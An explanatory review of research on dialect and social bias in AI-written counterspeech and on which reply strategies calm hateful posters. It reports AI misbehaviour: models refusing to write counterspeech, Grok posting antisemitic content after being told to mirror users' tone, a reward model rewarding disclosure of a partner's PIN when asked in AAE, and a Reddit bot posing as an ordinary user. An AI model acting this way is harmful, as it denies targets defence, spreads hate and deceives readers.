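A model may understand a post and still rate its writer lower because of the dialect. This is covert dialect bias, a negative judgement that the dialect alone triggers, without any mention of race. Researchers measure it with the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics. In the original version, people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and describe each speaker's character. If the speakers say the same thing, differences in the descriptions point to attitudes towards the dialects.

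Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models. They placed an AAE or SAE text in a sentence such as "A person who says … is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective. The score for each adjective is the average, over many texts, of

log [ P(adjective after the AAE text) / P(adjective after the SAE text) ].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after an AAE text and 1 per cent after its SAE counterpart, that pair scores log 2, or about 0.7. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference, and a negative score means the model gives the adjective a higher probability after the SAE text.

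The models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English (AAE) were more negative than any that experiments had ever recorded in people's views of African Americans, and most resembled those from before the civil rights movement. Yet when the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models described them much more positively. The models were also more likely to give AAE speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. Training on human feedback, a standard way of making models helpful and inoffensive, did not solve the problem.

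No study has shown that these associations change the wording of counterspeech. They plausibly could, since a model that associates AAE with aggression might write a sterner reply to an AAE post than to the same post in SAE. An operator who checked the replies only for racist words would miss this, because each reply might seem acceptable on its own.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of writing in a dialect and stating an identity. They had two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, complete about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some conditions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he gave no biography and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or SAE.

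Gemma was the only model that left any sentences incomplete, usually because it asked for the "full prompt" rather than refusing outright. It sidestepped the task this way 630 times when the user said he was Black, compared with 116 times when the instruction was in AAE. Haq and Saldías call the lower figure a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect got past the model's safety training. But the SAE instruction without a biography produced 95 such failures, slightly fewer than the AAE one. On these figures, the biography caused the failures, and writing in AAE made little difference.

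The answers to AAE instructions were also slightly more negative. The researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability that a text portrays its subject negatively, then compared each answer with the original Wikipedia sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers were 0.005 less negative than in the corresponding white condition when the user said he was Black, and 0.006 more negative when he wrote in AAE. The dialect effect is in the direction that Hofmann and colleagues found, but it is tiny and rests on one invented, rather garbled AAE instruction, which included the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". An operator who adds a biography guessing the writer's race to the prompt may change the reply more than the writer's dialect does.

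A model's judgement of a text can also depend on what other text it is given. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAE tweets and SAE versions with the same intent. Three models rated each version from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first separately and then side by side. The researchers measured the gap between versions with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

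Even when they rated each tweet separately, all three models rated the SAE versions more favourably on nearly every trait. The gap was widest for traits related to clarity and refinement, and for articulateness it ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Showing the tweets side by side widened most of the gaps. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, they grew by an average of 52 per cent. Telling the models which tweet was in which dialect generally widened the side-by-side gaps further. This suggests that an instruction such as "the author writes in AAE, so be fair" could backfire, although the researchers didn't test that wording. Asking the models to be fair and unbiased often reduced the gaps, but the results varied from run to run.

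Kondapally and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by training Llama-3.1-8B to give the AAE versions of tweets the same scores it had given the SAE versions. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, where the bias was strongest, the gap narrowed for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but widened for the other eight traits, including intelligence and politeness.

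This creates a dilemma for counterspeech, because the thread helps a model tell a defender from an attacker but often places comments in AAE next to comments in the other dialect. Threads differ from matched pairs of tweets, and nobody has tested whether they have the same effect. Including the thread makes sense, since misunderstanding a post is the more obvious danger. The operator could ask the model only to answer the post, and never to rank or describe the people in the conversation.

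### How replies sound to native speakers

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply to people writing in ten varieties of English: standard American English, standard British English, AAE, and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The researchers gave the models roughly 50 real messages in each variety, mostly letters, texts and social media posts about everyday matters. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales.

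The raters found replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 19 per cent more stereotyping, 25 per cent more demeaning and 15 per cent more condescending than replies to the two standard ones. They also rated the model's understanding of the message 9 per cent lower. These figures are for GPT-3.5 answering in its normal style, since the researchers tested GPT-4 only when it was imitating the writer.

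The averages also hide large differences between varieties. AAE speakers found the replies more condescending and less natural than speakers of the standard varieties did, but they were the only one of the eight groups that did not also find them more stereotyping. Replies to AAE and Irish English were the least demeaning of the eight, and replies to Indian and Jamaican English were the most. An operator who checks only AAE could easily miss worse treatment of users who write in Jamaican or Indian English.

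Each group of speakers rated only the replies to its own variety, so some of the differences may come from the raters rather than the replies. The messages also came from different platforms, with the AAE ones from Twitter and the standard American ones from Reddit. Fleisig and colleagues also found that speakers of the other varieties generally rated the replies as more respectful than speakers of standard American English did, possibly because they associated standard English with respect. Still, condescension in friendly chat is concerning for counterspeech, because a reply that publicly tells someone they are wrong gives them far more reason to take offence than a reply about travel plans.

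### Why models answer in standard English

GPT-3.5 almost never answered African American English (AAE) in AAE. Its replies kept only two of the 63 distinctive AAE features in the messages, or 3 per cent. Its replies to standard American English kept 78 per cent of that variety's distinctive features.

Part of the reason is probably that AAE is scarce in the text models learn from, but later training also contributes. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, then train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. They use its scores to train the chat model to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives answers in AAE lower scores, the chat model will learn to avoid it.

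Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, gave 17 reward models prompts in AAE, each with the same answer in AAE and in SAE. All 17 preferred the SAE answer, with Cohen's d between 0.34 and 0.85. When both the prompts and the answers were in AAE, the models' accuracy at choosing the better of two answers fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was in AAE.

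However, the AAE came from rule-based software, and some of the rules changed the spelling to imitate pronunciation. In an earlier test, AAE-speaking students rated texts from the spelling software only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have been penalising clumsy writing as well as dialect. When Mire and colleagues used real AAE texts and SAE translations by people, the pattern disappeared. Six reward models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. This test isn't conclusive either, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. There is good evidence that reward models push answers towards SAE when the AAE is artificial, but only weak evidence that they do so with the real dialect.

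Wu and colleagues used real tweets to test which dialect language models predict. They split each tweet in two and compared the probability of an AAE ending with that of an SAE ending. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the endings were "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". All six models gave the SAE endings a higher probability on average, even after an AAE beginning. The preference for SAE was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose an ending. Gemma-3-27B chose the AAE ending 63 per cent of the time.

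Wu and colleagues call this silent correction. The name fits when software finishes a person's own sentence, but it fits a reply less well, because someone who answers an AAE speaker in SAE is using their own dialect and isn't necessarily correcting anything. Standard spellings are also more common in writing generally, so a model would assign them higher probability even if it treated both dialects fairly.

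In the interview study by De Timmerman and colleagues, the models had to write the next speaker's turn, which is closer to conversation. Between 5.0 and 7.5 per cent of the generated turns contained at least one of the five AAE features, compared with 14 per cent of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash used AAE least when it reasoned first, although reasoning had made it much better at recognising the dialect. A model that understands AAE well may therefore still answer in SAE unless the operator tells it otherwise.

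### Standard English or imitation

The operator has to decide whether to give that instruction. Suppose someone writes, "They be giving Somalis every new apartment and don't nobody ask us. Send them back." A formal reply in Standard American English might read, "It is incorrect that they are always giving Somalis every new apartment. Please express your concerns respectfully." A reply that imitates the writer's dialect might read, "Nah fam, they be workin' hard same as you, no cap. Ain't nobody gotta go nowhere, ya feel me?"

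The formal reply repeats the author's claim in standard grammar before rejecting it. The objection may be only to the claim, but the reply sounds like a correction of the author's grammar. The imitation adds slang and dropped letters that the author never used, so it sounds like someone doing an impression. It also suggests that it comes from a member of the author's community, which is untrue if a program wrote it. Both replies contain little about housing or the demand to send people back.

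Most of the evidence counts against imitating a writer's dialect. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, raters found its replies 9 per cent more stereotyping and rated its understanding 6 per cent lower. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but were 18 per cent more stereotyping. Among the raters, one Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT seemed to respond "like people like me", while an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect.

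Other studies of AAE speakers had similar findings. For *Finding a Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) built text chatbots that used different amounts of AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues report that AAE speakers gave lower ratings to the chatbots that used more AAE features. Mire and colleagues add that these speakers found an AAE chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role than an SAE one. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite research in which Black users felt alienated by AI writing tools both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it.

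Better technology may make imitation less crude. Wu and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when it reads AAE and when it reads the same text in SAE. They then added a little of that difference back while the model was writing:

h′ = h + βwv.

Here h is the activity in one layer of the model, v is the direction of the average difference, w is that layer's weight, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers changed only the four layers that seemed to matter most. Three native AAE speakers then compared continuations of 200 AAE texts with and without the adjustment. They judged the adjusted version more natural in 63 per cent of comparisons and the unadjusted one in 11 per cent. They called 5 per cent of the adjusted versions exaggerated, compared with 35 per cent of the unadjusted ones.

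The three speakers belonged to the research team, though they did not know which version was which. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so an operator who rents a model from a company such as OpenAI usually can't use it. The model was also continuing people's own tweets rather than replying to them. Even if a program could write perfect AAE, a person who tweets in AAE might resent a machine using it to rebuke them.

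For replies in the operator's own name, short and informal SAE is the safer choice. The reply should address what the author meant without correcting the author's grammar. The system might answer, "You should get a say in who gets those apartments. But the Somali families didn't take that from you, and sending them away won't give it back." No study has tested this kind of reply on AAE speakers either, but it avoids the faults that raters noticed in the other two. The operator still needs AAE speakers to check that the replies respond to what people said.

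The choice is different when a tool drafts replies for people to post under their own names. If an AAE speaker pastes in her notes and the tool returns polished SAE, it changes how she sounds to her friends. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Black users wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses AAE. The tool could keep her wording wherever possible and offer an SAE version only if she asks.

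## Social and racial bias in what the replies say

A reply can be polite and fluent, and avoid talking down to people who write in dialect, but still be unfair in what it says about a group. It may repeat the stereotype it denies, defend only the group's "good" members, or insult the group that the hateful post's author belongs to. Researchers have measured openly hateful replies fairly often, but they have hardly studied these subtler faults. Models may also defend some groups less well than others, but this is largely unknown because researchers rarely report results for each target group.

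### Four faults

If the system answers the comment about Somali families with "Not all Somalis are spongers," it denies that every Somali sponges but implies that many do, and it repeats the insult to everyone in the thread. Models have made worse versions of this mistake. Bonaldi (2025), in *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis on generating counterspeech, quotes a reply from an older model, BART, to the claim that Islam promotes terror. The reply called most Muslims peaceful, then asked how anyone could say this about "a religion that promotes terror and war". Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, found a reply that praised gay people as "a diverse and vibrant community" but referred to them by the slur used in the comment it was answering.

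A friendlier reply might be "The Somalis on my street work hard and pay their taxes," but this makes a family's right to live there depend on good behaviour and doesn't defend Somalis who are ill or out of work. The model that reused the slur, Cohere's Command-R 7B, also made this mistake when it answered a claim that Jews are greedy by listing Jewish contributions to science, art and business. People do the same, and models learn it from them. One reply that Bonaldi presents as a good example defends migrants on the ground that Britain's health service would fail without them. It may be better to point out that the trait isn't unique to the group, as in "People from every background lose their jobs." *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes an earlier study in which raters liked replies of this kind.

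A reply could also attack the author's own social group: "What do you expect from people round here? None of them finished school." That insults many neighbours who wrote nothing. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) distinguishes replies about the author or the author's group from replies about the target and replies about the content of the message. Replies about the content are the least likely to insult the author's group. Models seem less prone to abuse than people. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined replies to 853 offensive comments on news stories and found hostile language in 16.0 per cent of the human replies and 6.9 per cent of the model-written ones. These figures cover every kind of abuse, so insults to a whole group must be rarer, but they do occur. Command-R answered one threatening tweet with a sexist insult and a promise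 to report the writer to the authorities.

Unequal defence is harder to spot, because each reply may look fine by itself. Suppose the system answers an attack on Muslims with a specific rebuttal, but answers the same attack on Roma with "Hate is never the answer." An operator would notice the difference only by comparing the two replies.

### Which groups the training data covers

The original CONAN dataset, which much counterspeech research reuses, covers a single target, Muslims, in English, French and Italian. Its successor, Multi-Target CONAN, has 5,003 English pairs of hateful messages and replies. Bonaldi reports that she and her colleagues started with 880 pairs written by twenty experts from two organisations. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write more hateful messages and replies. Three trained student interns then accepted, edited or discarded each new pair, and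 the team retrained the model on the enlarged collection and repeated the process.

This method saved labour but made the coverage less even. Over the first rounds, some targets came to dominate and others disappeared, since a model trained on more text about one group tends to generate more about it. The team improved the balance by steering the model, for instance by giving it a target's name, but the finished dataset still has 1,335 pairs about Muslims, 352 about people of colour and 220 about disabled people. The experts' first pairs also covered Roma and overweight people, but neither group has its own category in the final count.

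The dataset also does not show whether members of these groups helped write the replies defending them. Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, note that the datasets they used, including both versions of CONAN, contain no demographic information about speakers, targets or annotators. They therefore decline to say how different communities would receive their models' replies.

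Bonaldi trained GPT-2 five times, leaving out one target group each time, and had it answer 600 attacks on the missing group. She scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a reply shares, in the same order, with the one in the dataset. Scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.26 when the training data included every group. Some of that drop comes from the method, because she scored the best of five replies when a group was left out and the best of twenty when none was. Replies that are worded differently from those in the dataset also aren't necessarily worse.

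The scores were highest for women and Muslims and lowest for LGBT+ people and Jews. Bonaldi suggests that the model could draw on replies about related groups, using those about Jews to defend Muslims and those about LGBT+ people to defend women. If so, a group with no closely related group in the data would do worst. GPT-2 once generated an attack on "muggleborns", the wizards with non-magical parents in the Harry Potter books, and a defence that began "We do not say that muggleborns are less likely to commit crimes."

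The training data of a large modern model covers far more groups than any counterspeech dataset does, so these gaps matter most to operators who train a small model on CONAN and least to those who prompt a large one. But that data is also uneven, and outsiders usually can't inspect it.

### Safety measures and generic replies

According to *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023), earlier work on generating counterspeech focused on style, such as politeness, and paid little attention to the stereotypes behind a message, so the replies would often fit any hateful post. Safety measures may make this worse. For *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) chose a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, because it seemed to have had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 risky test prompts. They had it answer 227 messages from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, both with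 and without an instruction to be careful, respectful and fair.

Seventeen volunteers gave 285 sets of ratings on five-point scales. Replies averaged 3.04 for cogency (the number and soundness of the arguments) with the safety instruction and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference. Scores for suitable tone were almost the same. Replies written with the instruction more often used phrases like "we should strive to" and "it is important to". The experiment tested a sentence in the prompt, not the safety training that commercial models receive, and the model is now very old. Most of the messages attacked ethnic groups, only 2 per cent attacked people for their gender, and the results include no comparison between targets.

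A more cogent reply can still be biased. In one pair of replies to a message dehumanising Black people, the reply generated with the safety instruction called the message harmful and appealed for a more just society. The reply generated without it said that the idea of Black people as "uncivilized" lacked scientific evidence. The second reply offers more of an argument, but it treats the insult as a hypothesis that evidence might have confirmed.

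Safety training can also stop a model from replying at all. Among the models Muhammad and her co-authors tested, two small Llama 3.2 models refused 10.1 and 4.5 per cent of requests, typically with a statement that they could not generate harmful content. If a system automatically posted that statement under the attack, it would look as if defending the target were harmful. Refusals may also be uneven across targets. In tests by Ngueajio and colleagues, only Command-R refused, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and sexist insults triggered the refusals. A model that follows this pattern leaves women undefended more often than other targets.

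### Personas and profiles in the prompt

Ngueajio and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 7B and Llama 3.1 70B to answer the 5,003 hateful messages in Multi-Target CONAN and 2,000 tweets from a dataset about women and immigrants. They used a plain request and two requests that gave the model a persona, or assigned role, as either a worker at a non-governmental organisation or a compassionate worker at one. A classifier then estimated how many replies were themselves hateful. The figures for Multi-Target CONAN were as follows.

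| Model | Plain request | Worker | Compassionate worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.99% | 3.00% | 1.48% |
| Command-R 7B | 5.61% | 4.79% | 2.22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.12% |

The job title made little difference, but asking for compassion roughly halved the rate of flagged replies for the two models that had the most. However, the classifier, like many detectors, often mistook a quoted attack for a new one, so some of the improvement may be only because compassionate replies quote the author less. The figures pool all the target groups, so they can't show whether the prompts helped some groups more than others.

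The personas also made replies longer. On the same messages, Llama's average rose from 52 words to 106 with the worker persona and 122 with the compassionate worker persona, while the dataset's replies averaged 25. Most model replies required college-level reading skills, compared with roughly eighth-grade skills for the dataset's replies, so some of the people they defend would struggle to read them. When a tweet contained a sexist insult, Command-R often answered in the first person as though it were the woman under attack, although nobody had assigned it that persona.

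An operator can also put a profile of the person being answered in the prompt. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* describes 36 ways of adapting replies from Llama 2 13B, an older model. Some gave the model the person's ten previous posts, and others a summary of their style, vocabulary and interests. Light use of the thread and the person's history improved ratings, but several other combinations lowered them. Such a profile can introduce bias without mentioning race, because a description of someone's style can reveal their dialect. The experiment by Haq and Saldías suggested that an explicit demographic label is riskier still. It seems wiser to leave out any such label unless it has a proven benefit.

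### Telling the model what the stereotype is

If replies are generic because the model fails to identify the point of an attack, telling it which stereotype the message implies might help. The 2024 study of safety instructions tried this. Cogency averaged 3.38, compared with 3.18 when the model answered the message as a whole, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, from September 2026, annotators labelled 496 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian with the scope of the stereotype and the kind of trait it attributes to the group. The comment about the Somali families implies that Somalis are parasites. Its scope is universal, because it refers to "every one of them", and the trait is economic. Scope plausibly matters because it affects which answer works. One working family disproves a claim about "every" family, but a claim about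 "most" needs statistics, and a claim that laziness is "in their blood" needs an argument about biology.

Three native speakers of each language rated the replies that Ministral 8B, a small recent model, wrote to 25 messages. The English results, on five-point scales, were as follows.

| Information given to the model | Specific facts | Cogency | Overall | Votes for best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
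| Message only | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.89 | 6 |
| Message and implied stereotype | 2.37 | 2.79 | 3.64 | 2 |
| Message, scope and trait | 4.08 | 4.36 | 4.53 | 25 |
| All of these | 4.39 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 42 |

Naming only the stereotype made the replies slightly worse in English and Italian and hardly changed them in Spanish. Adding the scope and trait produced large gains in all three languages. The sample is small, but the gains are much bigger than those from changing the safety instruction in 2024. The main comparisons are between prompts and languages, so they could miss differences in how much the method helps each target group.

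People also supplied the labels, which a live system would have to infer. Even the English annotators agreed only moderately on whether a message contained a stereotype. A wrong label could put a new accusation into the thread. In one Italian example, the post used a crude insult for women who want abortions. The fully informed reply denied that such women are "morally weak" or "criminal", although the post made neither claim. Those words resemble the stereotype's label, "moral and criminal threat". The reply also repeated a sexist slur, so a method that makes replies more specific can also make them repeat more of the stereotype.

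### Invented facts

The "specific facts" score in that study measures how many facts a reply contains, not whether they are true, and a specific but false reply can do more damage than a vague one. If the system writes, "94 per cent of Somali adults in this town have jobs," and the author replies with the council's real figure of 61 per cent, bystanders may decide that the families' defenders lie, although the families never made the claim. The author also gains a new argument against the families that looks accurate.

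The interns who edited Multi-Target CONAN had to check every factual claim, and one error they corrected was the hate-crime figure in the reply about transgender people. *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* reports that raters in the earlier study disliked generated counter-evidence partly because many of the examples were wrong or were only opinions.

One remedy is retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it writes. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, built a library of 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. For each hateful message, their system finds three relevant paragraphs, summarises them and writes a reply of at most two sentences. Retrieval improved the replies' factual grounding and perceived effectiveness. But Damo and colleagues also cite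 a 2026 study in which experts still often had to edit replies drawn from supplied knowledge. Summarising can introduce mistakes, and a human rights report may not contain the local housing figure needed for the argument.

The library is also as uneven as the training data, though in a different way.

| Target | Pairs in Multi-Target CONAN | Documents in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1,335 | 417 |
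| Migrants | 957 | 3,845 |
| Women | 662 | 8,053 |
| LGBT+ people | 617 | 186 |
| Jews | 594 | 207 |
| People of colour | 352 | 4,878 |
| Disabled people | 220 | 1,738 |

Muslims have the most training examples but relatively few documents to retrieve, and the reverse is true for people of colour. Retrieval could therefore make up for limited training data for some groups but do little for others. A few good documents may be enough, so the counts alone don't prove that the replies are worse. The system should leave out any figure that no document supports.

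### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Competent models now rarely write replies that support a hateful post. In tests by Muhammad and her co-authors, 54 raters judged 36.7 per cent of the smallest model's replies to support the hate, compared with 0.4 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 0.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. Ministral's English replies scored about 4.6 out of 5 for safety, whatever information the model received.

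That doesn't show that the subtler faults have gone. Raters scored safety by whether a reply was respectful and attacked ideas instead of individuals, and "The Somalis on my street work hard" would pass easily. People who belong to the target group may notice more. Damo and colleagues found that raters who identified with the group under attack perceived the replies differently from raters who did not. Retrieval reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Automatic judges can't yet replace such raters, since *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that one model's agreement with people varied across target groups, though no group was consistently worst.

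None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably invent fewer facts and use fewer slurs than the ones above, but their replies could be better on average and still treat targets unequally.

### Grok, July 2025

Even a capable model can produce hate if its operator gives it bad instructions. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on X when they tag it. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Makhortykh and Kuznetsova note in *Digital Hate Review* that it also called itself "MechaHitler". Like an automated counterspeech system, Grok replied publicly to other people's posts without anyone approving the replies first, though it was not designed for counterspeech.

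In its public apology, xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions, not the underlying model. For about 16 hours, Grok ran on outdated instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts. The company suspended the bot's replies, removed the outdated code and reworked the system. This explanation comes from the party at fault, but the mechanism is plausible.

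Operators of counterspeech systems should worry about the instruction to match a post's tone, because some designs aim at something similar. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* includes versions trained on comments from political forums so that replies would fit the community's style. In a hostile thread, the prevailing style may be what the system is meant to oppose. A model needs the thread to understand a post, but its instructions should keep it from copying the thread's tone. The operator should retest the system after any change to those instructions.

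## Choosing a strategy: which replies calm an author and which provoke

A reply can be accurate and fair to every group and still enrage the person it answers, so the operator must also choose a strategy, such as an appeal to empathy or a warning, and a tone. The most reliable evidence comes from trials on Twitter in which people wrote the replies. In two of them, asking authors to consider how their words felt to the people they attacked raised the share who deleted their posts by roughly four to eight percentage points. The evidence that authors later wrote less hate is weaker. In another trial, polite public corrections made people's later retweets more toxic.

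### Why a reply might calm or provoke

Someone who writes "Every one of them comes here to sponge off the rest of us" under a local news story may assume that most readers agree. The reply "People round here don't talk about their neighbours like that" challenges this assumption by appealing to a descriptive norm, a belief about what people in a community usually do. The reply "We should be able to argue about housing without insulting anyone" appeals to a prescriptive norm, a belief about what they ought to do. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, expected both kinds of reminder to reduce aggression.

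An appeal to empathy draws the author's attention to the people who will read the insult. A warning such as "Your employer can read this" makes it seem riskier to leave the comment up. It can work without changing the author's opinion, but perhaps only while the author thinks someone is watching.

The same replies can also provoke the author. Someone who feels ordered to stop may post more out of reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom against pressure. A public rebuke shames the author in front of friends, which makes it harder to back down. It may also bring new readers to the comment, including allies who join in. Bilewicz and colleagues quote Adam Smith's remark that sympathy for a victim feeds resentment of the offender, so even a moving reply about the Somali families could prompt bystanders to attack the author.

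Several of these can happen at once. The author might delete the comment out of embarrassment and post a worse one elsewhere, or answer angrily while bystanders quietly withdraw their support. A study that counts only deletions, or only the next few comments in the thread, will miss the rest.

### Empathy, humour and warnings

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers randomly assigned each user to receive one empathetic, humorous or warning reply, or no reply. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other respect, so a later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the reply.

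One empathetic reply read, "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." The warnings reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet, and the humorous replies were animal pictures with captions telling the user to stop tweeting. The researchers posted all the replies from six accounts that gave no hint of gender, ethnicity or nationality.

Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet than users who got no reply (about 0.2 standard deviations). Over the next four weeks, they also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets (0.1 standard deviations). *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the Immigration Policy Lab's summary of the trial, reports this as a reduction of about a third. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

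The evidence for empathy is tentative. Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one will seem to change by luck. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.053 for deletion and 0.112 for later xenophobic tweets. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the reply had no effect, and researchers usually look for 0.05 or less.) Users in the empathy group also posted 91.6 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly, so some may just have tweeted less. That would still spare the people they might have attacked, but it wouldn't mean they had changed their minds, and it suggests that a reply can discourage harmless posts too.

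The trial doesn't prove that humour or warnings are ineffective either. "Please stop tweeting" under a picture of an animal is a poor test of a witty reply. The researchers mainly compared each strategy with sending no reply, so even though warnings had no clear effect, the trial doesn't prove that empathy works better. A later trial on X reused messages of this kind.

### Asking authors to change perspective

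Several of the same researchers then ran a larger trial with users in the United States. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,102 users who had posted xenophobic tweets, again assigned at random. One group received a message asking them to imagine reading their tweet as a member of the group it attacked. A second received a message describing a friend's or colleague's experience of such tweets, and a third was asked to think about the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter. A fourth received polite disapproval, which acknowledged the user's anger but objected to the language. The table combines the three messages about perspective.

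| Outcome over four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Only the rise in deletions after the perspective messages was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.012). Later tweets became less xenophobic in both groups that received replies, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Asking authors to recall an attack on themselves seemed to work slightly better than the other two perspective messages, but the difference was not statistically significant, and none of the three clearly worked better than disapproval.

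For an operator, the gain is between three and four extra deletions per hundred replies. Some of the tweets' authors also answered the replies. Of the 418 answers the researchers classified, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. That is roughly 12 hostile answers per hundred replies, more than three times the number of extra deletions. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since an insult to the researchers' account may matter less than the deletion of a racist tweet. But a hostile answer can also attack the target again, and Gennaro and colleagues found no sign that any of the strategies provoked fewer hostile answers.

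No group in the trial received a neutral reply, such as a remark about the weather, because the researchers feared that this would promote the hateful tweet. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of getting any reply from a stranger.

### The author's own audience

How an author reacts may depend on who else is reading. In 2018, Siegel and Badaan randomly assigned replies to 957 users, mostly in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims (*#No2Sectarianism*, 2020). One reply was a plain reprimand. Others added a reminder that Sunnis and Shia share an Arab or a Muslim identity, with or without an endorsement from prominent figures.

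Only the reminder of a shared religion, backed by an endorsement, worked consistently. Compared with no reply, it reduced the average number of anti-Shia tweets by 0.9 on the first day and by 6.4 between days 15 and 30. An operator could in principle have a language model quote a respected religious leader, but only using words the leader really said. The operator might not get the same result in another country or conflict.

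The plain reprimand had almost no effect on average, but users reacted differently depending on whom they followed. On the first day, it reduced anti-Shia tweets by 0.9 among users who followed relatively few people posting such content and increased them by 0.6 among users who followed many. This fits the idea that an author surrounded by allies can gain standing by defying a critic. However, the increase was no longer statistically significant after the first day, and comparing many subgroups sometimes produces a striking contrast by chance. The endorsed religious message reduced anti-Shia tweets even in the more hostile networks, so replies to authors with many allies don't always backfire.

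### A polite bot and a polite correction

Bilewicz and colleagues tested a program that monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When it detected a personal attack, it waited a few minutes and posted a reply assembled from ready-made parts, under an account that posed as an ordinary male user. Some replies expressed understanding and then disapproval, as in "I kind of get how you feel. but please don't offend anybody." Others appealed to general norms of respect or to empathy with the person attacked. The table shows what share of users' comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

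| Reply | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three kinds of reply were followed by a significant fall, with no significant difference between them. This is encouraging for automation, because the program needed no language model or tailored argument. But the researchers didn't assign users at random. The users who got no reply came from other forums, where attitudes and moderation may have differed. The program also replied just after an outburst, when people often calm down anyway, whereas the researchers picked a random moment for the comparison group. They selected users partly by how much they commented afterwards, which could exclude people who took offence and left. Four of the seven researchers worked for the company that built the detector.

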